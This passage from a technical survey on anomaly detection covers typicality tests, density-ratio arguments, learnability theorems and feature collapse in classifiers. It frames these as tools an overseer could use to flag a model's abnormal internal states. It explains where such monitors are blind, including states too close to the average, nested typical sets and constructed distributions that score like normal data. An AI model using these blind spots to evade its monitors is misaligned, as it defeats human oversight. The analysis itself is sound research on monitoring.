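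So a state can be abnormal because it is too close to the average. The average of two independent samples lies only about 19.6 from the center, far inside the shell, and has a higher density than either sample. In this example, the Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the center. A monitor that flags only large distances would give the center a score of 0 and every normal state a score near 27.7, so it would rate the center as the most normal state. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter, describes the same problem for density models in general, which assign higher likelihoods to anomalies that are closer to the peak than normal data is.

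### The test, step by step

A neural network's typical set has no simple formula like the one for a Gaussian. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore work with likelihoods alone, and they test a batch of $M$ inputs at a time:

1. Estimate the entropy by averaging $-\log p(x)$ over the training data. Call the result $\hat{\mathbb{H}}$.
2. Draw 50 batches of size $M$, with replacement, from normal data that the model has not trained on. For each batch, compute the test statistic
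$$\hat\epsilon=\left|-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p(x_m)-\hat{\mathbb{H}}\right|.$$
3. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these 50 values. This is the bootstrap, a way of estimating how much a statistic varies by resampling the data at hand.
4. Compute $\hat\epsilon$ for each new batch and flag the batch if the value exceeds the threshold.

The first three steps happen before deployment. The second step uses held-out data because models usually assign slightly higher likelihoods to their training data than to new data of the same kind.

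In theory, the first step should use the model's own entropy, which one can estimate from samples the model generates. Nalisnick and colleagues tried this, and it mostly worked worse than using the training data. With Glow trained on FashionMNIST clothing images, the sample-based version flagged no batches of 10 or 25 images from NotMNIST, a collection of letters in many fonts. The version based on training data flagged 69% of the batches of 10 and 100% of the batches of 25. The version that worked better therefore checks whether new inputs have likelihoods similar to those of the training data, which is not quite the same as checking whether they belong to the model's typical set.

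Batches help because the likelihoods of single images vary widely. If the images are independent, averaging the likelihoods of $M$ images divides the spread by $\sqrt M$, so averages over ten images vary less than half as much as averages over two. However, the result applies to the whole batch and doesn't show which image was responsible.

### What it caught

The table gives the share of batches that the test flagged.

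| Model and training data | Test images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | New CIFAR-10 photographs | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet photographs | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, house numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | House numbers | 78% | 100% | 100% |
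| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 photographs | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | New clothing pictures | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | Handwritten digits | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The typicality test works well on the pair of image collections that made the problem famous. It needs only ten images of house numbers to detect them reliably, with false alarms on 1% of normal batches. A threshold that flags only low likelihoods would miss nearly all of the house numbers.

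An ordinary *t*-test, which checks whether two averages differ, did about as well. It flagged 44% of the pairs of house numbers and every batch of ten. Most of the gain seems to come from treating high likelihoods as suspicious too, and little from how the typicality test is built.

### What it missed

With PixelCNN, the test almost never flagged letters. It flagged 1% of letter batches of 25, compared with 5% of real clothing batches of the same size. The likelihoods of the two collections overlap almost perfectly. The model still contained the information needed to tell them apart, since another test, which compares how the likelihood changes with each pixel, flagged every batch of ten letters. That test was much worse on handwritten digits, flagging 27% of batches of ten, while the typicality test flagged all of them.

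The test also failed on CIFAR-100. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only about 20% of batches, even when each contained 150 images. Nalisnick and colleagues write that this is unsurprising because CIFAR-10 is a subset of CIFAR-100. But their theory predicts trouble in the opposite case, when the new data lie inside the model's typical set. A simpler explanation is that both datasets come from the same larger archive of tiny images, so their images have similar likelihoods.

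The worst failure involved Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The likelihoods of held-out faces, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 all peaked at nearly the same value. When Nalisnick and colleagues computed the test statistic on whole collections, it was smaller for the CIFAR images than for held-out faces, meaning that photographs of trucks and frogs counted as more typical of the training data than faces did. Any threshold low enough to reject the CIFAR images would also reject the held-out faces, and larger batches would make this wrong ordering more certain.

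These failures depend on the model as much as on the data. A variational autoencoder trained on the same clothing pictures flagged 99% of *pairs* of letters, while PixelCNN flagged 1%. Neither PixelCNN nor the autoencoder had such a strong overlap between faces and CIFAR images. An overseer who has not seen the anomalies has no obvious way to know beforehand which model will separate them from normal data.

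### When one typical set lies inside another

Nalisnick and colleagues prove that, with large enough batches, the test detects any other distribution $q$ except when $q$'s typical set lies inside the typical set of the model $p$. As the batch grows, the average information content of data from $q$ approaches its expected value, so the test statistic approaches

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_q[-\log p(x)]-\mathbb{H}[p]\,\right|.$$

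If this is above zero, a large enough batch reveals the difference. If it is zero, a long batch from $q$ almost always has an average information content close to the model's entropy, which is the condition for belonging to the model's typical set. The typical batches of $q$ are therefore also typical batches of $p$, and the test cannot distinguish the two distributions.

By the entropy formula from the previous section, this happens when

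$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\Vert\,p)+\mathbb{H}[q]=\mathbb{H}[p].$$

New data can fit the model badly and still pass the typicality test if their entropy is lower than that of normal data by an amount equal to their divergence from the model. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem object to the test because it accounts for the entropy of normal data but not of new data.

The camera from the previous section normally sends black frames half the time and a mix of 50 scenes the other half. If it breaks and sends only black frames, the average information content falls from 3.82 bits to 1, and the test catches the fault. But if it sends black frames half the time and a single scene the other half, the average is unchanged, because a black frame still carries 1 bit and any scene 6.64 bits. The test will miss this fault at any batch size, although anyone watching the pictures would notice it quickly.

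Such cases are more likely when the distribution of normal data is more varied. The logarithm of the typical set's size is at most $M(\mathbb{H}+\epsilon)$, so a model with higher entropy can have a larger typical set, which leaves more room for data from other distributions to fall inside it.

The proof also assumes that the whole batch comes from the other distribution. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) points out that a few abnormal inputs hardly move the average if they fall in regions of moderate density. In a batch of 24 photographs and one house number, the house number shifts the average by only one twenty-fifth of the difference between the two collections. Unusually high and unusually low likelihoods in the same batch can also cancel out.

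### From sequences to a single point

An overseer who wants to stop one bad answer can't wait for a batch of them. But typicality is strictly a property of sequences, and the guarantee that nearly everything normal is typical holds only for long ones. A single frame from the working camera carries either 1 bit or 6.64 bits. Neither is close to the average of 3.82, so if the tolerance is small, no single normal frame is typical.

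The Gaussian example avoided this problem because its 768 coordinates are independent. The log density of the vector is a sum of 768 separate terms, so a single vector can be treated as a sequence of 768 independent values. *SCOPED* (2025), which proposes a detector built on diffusion models, relies on the same extension to sequences of length one. This extension assumes that the log densities of individual normal points cluster tightly around their average.

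That assumption lacks a general proof. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) write in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* that they know of supporting results for only two families of distributions. These are log-concave distributions, which have a single peak like the Gaussian, and stationary ergodic processes, which are roughly sequences whose statistics stay the same throughout and can be estimated from any one long run. Natural images belong to neither family. The assumption is no safer for internal states, because rescaling them by their covariance removes linear correlations between coordinates but does not make the coordinates independent. An overseer can at least check directly whether scores cluster by computing them for held-out normal states.

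Wang and colleagues measured how much a two-sided score helps on single images. They compared flagging images whose likelihood was far from the median for normal data, in either direction, with flagging only those with low likelihood. They also tried their own "white noise" test, which predicts each pixel value from the earlier ones, subtracts the prediction from the actual value, and looks for patterns in the remainder. Normal images should leave no patterns. The entries are AUROCs for PixelCNN-type models.

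| Normal data | Unfamiliar data | Low likelihood only | Two-sided | White noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Celebrity faces | House numbers | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Celebrity faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The two-sided score turns a reversed ranking into a moderately good one. On faces under the CIFAR-10 model, where plain likelihood already worked, it does worse because it also wrongly flags some ordinary images with high likelihoods. On tabular data, where reversals are rare, Kim and colleagues likewise found the typicality test worse than plain likelihood on every overall measure.

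Even in the ideal Gaussian case, a point can have exactly the right density and still be abnormal. One version of the test checks only the length of a flow's latent vector, which should be near $\sqrt d$ for normal inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty* (Osada, Takahashi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the vector $(\sqrt5,0,0,0,0)$ in five dimensions. Its length is right, but four coordinates that should vary are exactly zero. In 768 dimensions, the equivalent vector has one coordinate of 27.7, when a normal coordinate rarely exceeds 3. The test still passes it because all vectors of the same length have the same density.

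This version also did badly on some real data. In experiments by Nalisnick and colleagues, it flagged only 35% of batches of 25 house numbers under the CIFAR-10 model, and none of the batches of handwritten digits under a Glow model trained on clothing. They suggest that real flows do not produce truly Gaussian latent vectors, and that the volume term adds useful information to the full likelihood.

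Researchers still use typicality despite these problems. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2024) combines it with likelihood in a single score for detecting degraded images. *LACToS* (2026) applies it to regions within an image to locate the abnormal part.

### Does typicality explain the high likelihoods?

The test could work even if typical sets did not explain the original reversals. According to the typical set hypothesis, which offers that explanation, house numbers have high density under the distribution behind CIFAR-10. They never appear in the dataset because the region they occupy is too small to hold much probability, like the center of the Gaussian.

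Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject this and blame errors in the fitted model. They would not expect the distribution behind CIFAR-10 to produce a house number even with infinitely many samples, though they admit nobody can test this assumption.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that the alternative has strange consequences. If both distributions can produce the same images, no detector can separate them perfectly, and a wrong model can detect better than the right one. To demonstrate this, they treated a trained Glow model as the true distribution and trained a second Glow on 40,000 images generated by the first. The second modeled those images less well, at 3.67 bits per dimension compared with 3.45 for the first, but it detected celebrity faces slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.98 compared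 with 0.96.

Another of their objections is that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. In the coin example, replacing one sequence with 75 heads in the typical set with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly higher total probability, so neither size nor probability is a reason to exclude all heads. That is correct, but the kinds of faults the overseer expects can be a reason. A coin stuck on heads produces all heads, whereas hardly any fault would produce one particular mixed sequence. The typical set is a sensible choice if the overseer assumes that failures will be unusually regular, but that assumption cannot come from the normal data.

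A wrong model can still generate good images and score well on new data, because the error can be very small, as Zhang and colleagues show. Suppose the true distribution has a million equally likely outcomes, and the model moves 1% of the probability onto 10,000 impossible ones. Each impossible outcome then has a probability of $10^{-6}$, higher than the $0.99\times10^{-6}$ of each real one, but the model's average log-likelihood on real data falls by only 0.01 nats, from −13.8155 to −13.8255. With 100 impossible outcomes, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to make each one more likely than a real one, and the loss is about 0.0001 nats. Ordinary measures of quality would not reveal an error this small.

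On this view, the typicality test works because it corrects for a known fault. If a model wrongly assigns very high likelihoods to some unfamiliar images, those likelihoods will be further from the training average than those of normal images, and a two-sided test will catch them. The test's success is therefore not evidence for the typical set hypothesis. An even earlier paper, *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019), makes a related point by fitting a single bell curve to data it cannot describe well. The curve peaks at zero, a value that is highly atypical of the data.

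Wang and colleagues defended the typicality explanation a year before Zhang and colleagues published theirs. Wang's evidence includes a plain Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10, which also ranks house numbers as more likely than CIFAR-10 images, with an AUROC of 0.02, so the problem is not limited to deep networks. This conflicts with Just and Ghosal's result, in which a Gaussian separated the same two datasets perfectly in the expected direction. Differences in fitting or image preparation may explain the conflict. A Gaussian is also a poor model of photographs, so its failure does not rule out misestimation.

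Nobody knows the true density of photographs, so their other experiment used a variational autoencoder as the true distribution. They made outliers by setting half of its latent code to zero, which moves the code toward the center and should raise the density. They then trained two other models on 80,000 samples. Both gave the outliers higher likelihoods than normal samples, as a correct model should. But one of them, an energy-based model, separated the two groups much less clearly than the true distribution did. High likelihoods for outliers can therefore be correct, but a model's densities away from its training data remain unreliable. The experiment cannot show that high likelihoods for house numbers are correct, because this autoencoder can produce its outliers by construction.

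Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) reply directly to Zhang and colleagues in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. They agree that the unfamiliar images lie in regions of high density and negligible probability, but dispute that poor fit is the cause. Their evidence is that models give even their own generated images lower likelihoods than unfamiliar ones. This is a weak objection, since a model with exactly the small error that Zhang and colleagues describe would do the same. Kamkari and colleagues also accept that a good model can differ from the true distribution in regions of tiny volume, so the two positions are closer than they appear.

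Kamkari and colleagues also explain how volume can become so small. Suppose a model's probability lies along a flat sheet and a thin thread in three-dimensional space, each one ten-thousandth as thick as it is long. Even if only one sample in a thousand comes from the thread, the density at its middle is ten times the density at the middle of the sheet. Simple images resemble the thread because they vary in fewer ways. Kamkari and colleagues therefore estimate the number of directions in which the model's high-density region extends around an image, and accept the image as normal only if both this number and the likelihood are high.

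For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC from 0.063 to 0.936 on house numbers and from 0.391 to 0.655 on faces. Unlike the two-sided score, it did not reduce performance where likelihood already worked. These figures somewhat overstate what an overseer could achieve, because they use the best pair of thresholds for each false-alarm rate, and an overseer without examples of anomalies could not know which pair that is.

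The typical set hypothesis and the misestimation account both explain likelihoods that are too high, but neither explains why a model of faces gives photographs of trucks and frogs an ordinary likelihood. Li and colleagues conclude that typicality has "very similar pathologies" to density. The results on faces and letters support this conclusion, because a two-sided threshold catches data that score unusually high but misses abnormal data that score the same as normal data.

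## Can a detector find anomalies without knowing what they look like?

Several theoretical results show that no score computed from normal data alone works against every kind of anomaly, even if the model is perfect and the data unlimited. A better model of normal data would therefore not fix all the failures of density and typicality tests.

### The same data in other coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, assume a perfect density model, which sets aside the dispute over misestimation, and examine what happens to its scores when we describe the same data in different coordinates. For example, we can record the power of a sound in watts or decibels. Each value in watts corresponds to exactly one in decibels, so the change is invertible and loses no information.

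It does change the density, however. As in a normalizing flow, density falls wherever the new coordinate stretches the old one. In one dimension, an increasing function $f$ turns the density $p(x)$ into

$$p_Z(f(x))=\frac{p(x)}{f'(x)}.$$

Now let $f$ be the cumulative distribution function $F$, which gives the share of normal data below $x$. The slope of $F$ at $x$ is $p(x)$, so the new density is $p(x)/p(x)=1$ everywhere.

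Suppose normal sensor readings follow a standard bell curve. Only about one normal reading in 32,000 exceeds 4, and the density at 0 is about 3,000 times the density at 4. In the new coordinate, 0 becomes 0.5 and 4 becomes 0.99997, and both have a density of 1. We can still recover the reading of 4 from 0.99997, but a density threshold can no longer distinguish it from a reading of 0. The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues fails too, because the log density is 0 everywhere and the entropy is also 0, which makes the test statistic 0 for any batch of readings.

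The same construction works in many dimensions. Applying a cumulative distribution function to each coordinate, given the coordinates before it, produces a uniform distribution over a cube. Le Lan and Dinh also show how to transform the data so that the points rank by density in almost any order. If $s(x)$ is the desired score, a function with slope $p(x)/s(x)$ gives each point $x$ the density $s(x)$, so the densest points can become the least dense. This requires changing only one coordinate, regardless of the number of dimensions.

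Normalizing flows aim for latent vectors with a standard Gaussian distribution, but fixing the distribution does not determine which points are normal. Le Lan and Dinh prove that in two or more dimensions, for any two points, an invertible change of coordinates can swap their densities and leave the overall distribution unchanged. The proof first makes the distribution uniform. It then rotates a small disc containing both points, by half a turn at their radius and by less and less toward the edge. This rotation preserves area, so the distribution stays uniform, and undoing the first step restores the original distribution with the two points exchanged.

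Coordinates can mislead a detector even when nobody designed them to. Le Lan and Dinh generated a picture of 15,625 pixels, nearly all of them close to black. About one pixel in 1,000 was white, and one in 10,000 was a particular dark gray. The black pixels were spread over a cube of color values with a volume of 1,000, and the white ones over a cube with a volume of 1. White pixels were therefore a thousand times rarer but filled a thousandth of the volume, so the two densities were equal. As a result, density and typicality tests miss the white pixels, which a person looking at the picture would pick out, and flag only the gray ones.

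### Should the verdict depend on the coordinates?

Le Lan and Dinh propose the principle that, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, an anomaly detector should give the same results after any continuous, invertible change of coordinates. They argue by analogy with classification. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after re-encoding, and with enough labeled examples a classifier could learn to recognize the cat in either encoding.

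Reviewers for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rejected an early version of the paper mainly because they disagreed with the principle. TransferLab, a website that reviews machine-learning research, agrees with them and illustrates the problem with a story. Some scientists study a particle whose state is a number between 0 and 1. They know that states are evenly spread except in one short interval, where they are half as common, but they don't know where that interval is. Their instrument can only show which of two particles has the higher state, so they compare each particle with many others and record the share that is lower. That share is the cumulative distribution function, so their records are uniform wherever the interval lies, and the scientists can't locate it however much data they collect.

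A detector that satisfied the principle would have to perform equally well on these records and on the original states, so it could never reliably find a region of low density. Classification avoids this problem because each point keeps its label when the coordinates change. A detector trained only on normal data has no labels, so it relies mostly on the spacing of the points.

We can therefore learn little about what is anomalous from a cloud of normal points, whether it is I-shaped, ring-shaped or Gaussian, until we decide which distances matter. For example, the center of a 768-dimensional Gaussian has the highest density in ordinary coordinates. But if we describe each point by its direction and its distance $r$ from the center, the density of $r$ is proportional to $r^{767}e^{-r^2/2}$, which is zero at the center and peaks near 27.7. TransferLab points out that a plain density threshold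 on this distance treats only the shell around that peak as normal, much as the typicality test does. Anyone who chooses this coordinate is assuming that the length of a vector is what matters.

The reviewers were probably right that the principle is too demanding, but density scores still work only when the coordinates encode prior knowledge, so that points far apart differ in ways the overseer cares about. Le Lan and Dinh want researchers to state that knowledge openly, and the two sides hardly disagree on this. Researchers often supply it by using the features of a trained network as coordinates.

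Rotating or rescaling the representation space leaves the Mahalanobis distances of internal states unchanged, because the covariance matrix changes along with the states. Nonlinear changes of coordinates alter these distances, and the layers of a neural network are nonlinear. The same input can therefore be an outlier at one layer and typical at the next, even if no information is lost in between.

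Zhang and colleagues object that some anomalies remain anomalous in any coordinates. If normal data never occur in a region, the density there is zero, and changing coordinates can't raise it. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even the faintest Gaussian noise would make the density of images positive everywhere. The dispute makes little practical difference to an overseer, because a finite reference set can't show whether a state is impossible or only rare.

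### The best test compares two densities

Suppose the overseer knew the density of anomalies, $q(x)=p(x\mid\text{anomaly})$, as well as the density $p(x)$ of normal data. If a share $\pi$ of all cases are anomalies, Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(\text{anomaly}\mid x)=\frac{\pi\,q(x)}{\pi\,q(x)+(1-\pi)\,p(x)}.$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by $p(x)$ shows that the probability depends on $x$ only through the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$, and that it rises with this ratio. So ranking cases by the ratio is the same as ranking them by how likely they are to be anomalies.

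The ratio also gives the best alarm at any fixed false-alarm rate, as Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed in 1933. Flagging a small region around $x$ adds false alarms in proportion to $p(x)$ and catches anomalies in proportion to $q(x)$, so it pays to flag the points with the highest ratio first. To prove this, let $R$ be the region where $q(x)/p(x)$ exceeds some value $t$, and let $R'$ be any other region that produces no more false alarms. The difference in the share of anomalies they catch is

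$$\int_R q-\int_{R'}q=\int_{R\setminus R'}q-\int_{R'\setminus R}q\;\ge\;t\left(\int_{R\setminus R'}p-\int_{R'\setminus R}p\right)\ge 0.$$

The first inequality holds because $q$ is greater than $tp$ inside $R$ and at most $tp$ outside it. The second holds because $R'$ produces no more false alarms than $R$.

A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels, so the ratio satisfies Le Lan and Dinh's principle. But someone has to supply $q$. Li and colleagues stress that we generally learn nothing about the ratio from knowing $p(x)$. In the table, normal data always follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and only the anomalies differ.

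| Anomalies | Ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ | The best detector flags | Best AUROC | AUROC of low density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 2, standard deviation 1 | $e^{2x-2}$ | High values | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Mean −2, standard deviation 1 | $e^{-2x-2}$ | Low values | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 2 | $\tfrac12e^{3x^2/8}$ | Values far from 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation ½ | $2e^{-3x^2/2}$ | Values near 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

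A detector fitted only to normal data must behave the same way in all four cases, because the normal data are the same. Flagging points where normal data are rare is the best choice when anomalies are more widely spread than normal data, but it scores anomalies as more normal than the normal data when they are more concentrated.

If anomalies were spread evenly, $q$ would be constant and the ratio would be proportional to $1/p(x)$. Density scoring is therefore a likelihood-ratio test that implicitly assumes anomalies are evenly spread. TransferLab lists the conditions that usually justify it: anomalies are rare, they overlap little with normal data, and they don't concentrate in a small region. House numbers, which vary much less than photographs, fit the last condition poorly. This assumption also explains why density scores depend on the coordinates, since anomalies spread evenly in one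 set of coordinates are not spread evenly in another.

Some researchers still hope for a score that avoids the problem. *On Gradients of Deep Generative Models for Representation-Invariant Anomaly Detection* looks for one in the gradients of generative models. If such a score finds anomalies, it must rely on something other than the density of normal data, such as the structure of the model.

### Every score has a blind spot

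Zhang and colleagues prove that for any score there are anomalies it cannot detect. A score reduces a state made of hundreds of numbers to a single number, so many different states share the same score. We can therefore build a new distribution in which each score occurs exactly as often as before, but a different mix of states produces it. For instance, among the states with a given score, we could make half rarer and the other half more common. At every threshold, the detector flags the same share of the new distribution as of the normal one, so its AUROC is 0.5. The proof holds even if the score is computed from the exact $p(x)$, provided that normal states with the same score differ from each other.

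Their illustration uses a standard Gaussian in two dimensions. They move every point $(x_1,x_2)$ to a point $(z,z)$ on the diagonal at the same distance from the center. Density depends only on that distance, so neither a density test nor a typicality test can tell the moved points from normal ones. But normal points almost never fall exactly on the diagonal, so a detector that checked for it would make no mistakes. A milder version flips the sign of $x_2$ whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs, which empties two quarters of the plane. Density again has an AUROC of 0.5, while the best possible detector reaches 0.75, because half of the normal points also fall in the occupied quarters.

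We can conclude little about practice from the theorem alone, because real failures may fall outside the blind spot of the overseer's score. Combining several scores can also shrink the blind spot. The theorem covers only judgments about one input at a time. With a large batch from the moved distribution, almost any comparison with normal data would reveal the line.

A detector that rarely raises false alarms must accept most of the region where normal states fall. If every failure also falls in the region it accepts, the detector catches none of them. We can rule this out only by assuming something about the failures.

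### When detection can be learned

Learning theorists study which assumptions are enough to detect anomalies without seeing examples of them. The algorithm sees only normal examples but knows a list of possible pairs of normal and abnormal distributions. Detection is learnable if the algorithm comes arbitrarily close to the best available detector as the examples accumulate, whichever pair is the true one.

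*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that detection is not learnable if the detector must work for every possible pair of normal and abnormal distributions. One obstacle is that where normal and abnormal data overlap, the verdict that causes the fewest errors depends on how common anomalies are, which can't be learned from normal examples.

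Ruling out overlap between normal and abnormal cases is not enough either. Fang and colleagues show that, without overlap, ordinary fully connected networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that detection can remain unlearnable even with no limits on the detector. Their proof uses detectors that accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. If anomalies always take that one value, no finite sample of normal numbers is enough to identify it. They also show that no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ for all non-overlapping pairs, where $\alpha$ is the share of anomalies. If 10% of cases are anomalies, that limit is 9%, hardly better than the 10% error rate from accepting everything.

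Further assumptions make detection possible. The table summarizes Garov and Chaudhuri's results for data that don't overlap. The last column shows whether the overseer can know in advance how many examples are enough.

| Further assumption | Learnable? | Sample size known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A known minimum gap separates normal and abnormal data | Yes | If the normal region has a known maximum size |
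| The normal or the abnormal density has a known degree of smoothness | Yes | If the normal region has a known maximum size |
| The normal region is convex, meaning that it has no holes or dents | Not in two or more dimensions | No |
| The normal region is convex and no probability sits on its boundary | Yes | No |

If every anomaly is more than a distance $\tau$ from the normal region, a detector that accepts a new point only when it lies within $\tau$ of some normal example will never accept an anomaly. Its false alarms disappear as examples fill the normal region. This is the nearest-neighbor score with $k=1$ and a threshold of $\tau$. But the guarantee depends on the assumption that failures are outliers, which is what an overseer needs to check.

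The guarantee can also require more data than anyone could collect. Suppose normal states evenly filled a 768-dimensional ball of radius $2\tau$. Each example covers a ball of radius $\tau$, which has $1/2^{768}$ of the volume, so covering the whole region would take at least $10^{231}$ examples. If the states varied in only 20 dimensions, the same calculation would give about a million. Whether the method is practical therefore depends on how many dimensions normal states vary in, as well as on the gap.

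Fang and colleagues also consider the case where the normal distribution is one of finitely many known candidates. Detection is then learnable exactly when a single detector can do nearly as well as possible on normal data and on every kind of anomaly on the list. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri are more optimistic and suggest that detectors succeed on standard tests because real data often have helpful properties like those in the table.

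### One direction out of 768

An example with exact distributions shows how much an assumption can help a detector. Suppose normal states follow a standard Gaussian in 768 dimensions, and anomalies follow the same distribution shifted by three standard deviations in one direction. We can choose the axes so that the shift is along the first coordinate, $x_1$.

The log-likelihood ratio is then $3x_1-4.5$, so the best detector uses only $x_1$ out of the 768 coordinates. If the direction is unknown, a detector can use the squared distance from the mean, $S=\lVert x\rVert^2$, which ranks states in the same order as Mahalanobis distance or low density.

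For normal states, $S$ has a mean of 768 and a variance of $2\times768=1{,}536$. The shift adds $3^2=9$ to the mean and $4\times9=36$ to the variance. Both distributions are close to bell curves. With $\Phi(z)$ for the share of a standard bell curve below $z$, the AUROC is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{777-768}{\sqrt{1536+1572}}\right)=\Phi(0.16)\approx0.56.$$

For the detector that knows the direction, the means differ by 3 and each variance is 1:

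$$\Phi\left(\frac{3}{\sqrt{1+1}}\right)=\Phi(2.12)\approx0.98.$$

The gap is much wider at a 1% false-alarm rate. The threshold for $S$ is about 862, which is 2.15 standard deviations above the average anomaly, so the distance score catches only about 2% of anomalies. The threshold for $x_1$ is 2.33, and anomalies exceed it with probability $\Phi(3-2.33)$, or 75%. A two-sided typicality test does even worse than the distance score, with an AUROC of about 0.51.

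The shift is large, but random variation in 767 irrelevant coordinates hides it. The distance score performs worse as the number of irrelevant coordinates grows, while the detector that is given the direction keeps its AUROC of 0.98 and catches 75% of anomalies in every row.

| Dimensions | AUROC of distance | Anomalies caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 66% |
| 100 | 0.67 | 5% |
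| 768 | 0.56 | 2% |
| 4,096 | 0.53 | 1% |

To match the AUROC of the informed detector in 768 dimensions, the distance score would need a shift of more than 11 standard deviations.

Partial knowledge of an anomaly can help a lot. If the overseer knows only that a failure pushes a single coordinate far from zero, it can flag any state whose largest coordinate, ignoring signs, exceeds 4.36, which also gives 1% false alarms. This detector catches about 74% of anomalies when the shift is five standard deviations, compared with 5% for distance. But if a shift of the same size is spread equally over all the coordinates, each one moves by only 0.18, and the detector catches barely more than 1%. Distance still catches 5% because it treats all directions alike.

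Li and colleagues found a similar trade-off in the features of four image classifiers. They used the unfamiliar images themselves to select 32 to 256 directions, then computed Mahalanobis distance using only those directions. AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But in one classifier, directions chosen to detect one collection of unfamiliar images worsened detection of two others.

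A universal detector, one fitted to normal states that can be trusted to catch every kind of failure, is therefore impossible. Detectors that rely on a stated assumption about the failure are still possible, and the assumption can contain much less information than a labeled set of failures. Whether it holds for a given network depends on where that network's failures lie, which mathematics cannot establish.

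## Do unfamiliar inputs stand apart in a classifier's internal features?

This question has been studied most in image classifiers, where the features are the internal states at the last layer before the output. A classifier learns only to tell its training categories apart, and that task doesn't require the features of unknown kinds of objects to be in any particular region. Many detectors nevertheless assume that these features will be far from those of the training pictures.

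### What training throws away

Suppose we could summarize every picture by three numbers: whether it shows wings, whether it shows fur, and how long the muzzle is. A network that sorts airplanes, cats and trucks needs only the first two, so suppose it drops the third. Airplanes become (1, 0), cats (0, 1) and trucks (0, 0). A dog also becomes (0, 1), so no score computed from these two numbers can separate dogs from cats, and neither can a probe trained on labeled dogs.

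Li and colleagues tried this with a real network. They trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, to 95% accuracy on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, then showed it dogs. In a two-dimensional plot of the features, the dogs almost entirely overlapped with the cats, and detecting them by Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The example shows that the dogs were not outliers, but the network may still have represented the difference between dogs and cats in a direction the plot doesn't show.

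Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, explain in theory why a network would lose it. They treat training as minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}=I(x;z)-\beta\,I(z;y),$$

where $x$ is the input, $z$ the internal state and $y$ the correct label. The mutual information $I(a;b)$ is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. The first term penalizes every bit the state keeps about the input, and the second rewards bits that help predict the label. Now suppose all the training data come from one domain, such as X-rays. The features that mark a picture as an X-ray don't help with the diagnosis, so keeping two bits about them raises the loss by two and gains nothing. The best possible state keeps none.

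Real networks compress less than this, so some of the information survives, but it may be too little for reliable detection. Suppose half of all inputs come from outside the domain, and the state contains only 0.1 bits about which half an input belongs to. Fano's inequality then implies that every detector that reads this state must misjudge at least 31.6% of inputs. In tests by Yang and colleagues, models trained on medical images had an FPR@95 of 53% on handwritten digits. This means that when the threshold was set to accept 95% of medical images, the models also accepted 53% of the digits as normal, although no person would mistake a digit for a medical image.

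### How much of the difference survives

A detector may miss unfamiliar pictures because the features don't contain the difference, or because the detector underweights the direction that contains it. Li and colleagues used their oracle, the linear classifier trained on both normal and OOD features, to distinguish these cases. They tested four classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories against three unfamiliar collections: textures, the plants and animals of iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs of objects outside those categories.

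They split a detector's shortfall from a perfect AUROC into three parts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Mahalanobis distance scores 0.75, the same distance restricted to the most useful directions scores 0.87, and the oracle scores 0.93. They attribute the oracle's 0.07 shortfall to indistinguishable features. They attribute the 0.12 gained by choosing directions to irrelevant features, meaning variation that hides the difference. The remaining 0.06 has other causes.

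Both main parts were substantial. On the harder collections, even the oracle made clear errors. In the two vision transformers, a newer type of network than ResNet, irrelevant features explained nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the best achievable score. Two existing methods are designed to discount irrelevant directions using only normal data, but on ImageNet-OOD they either barely improved the transformers' results or made them worse.

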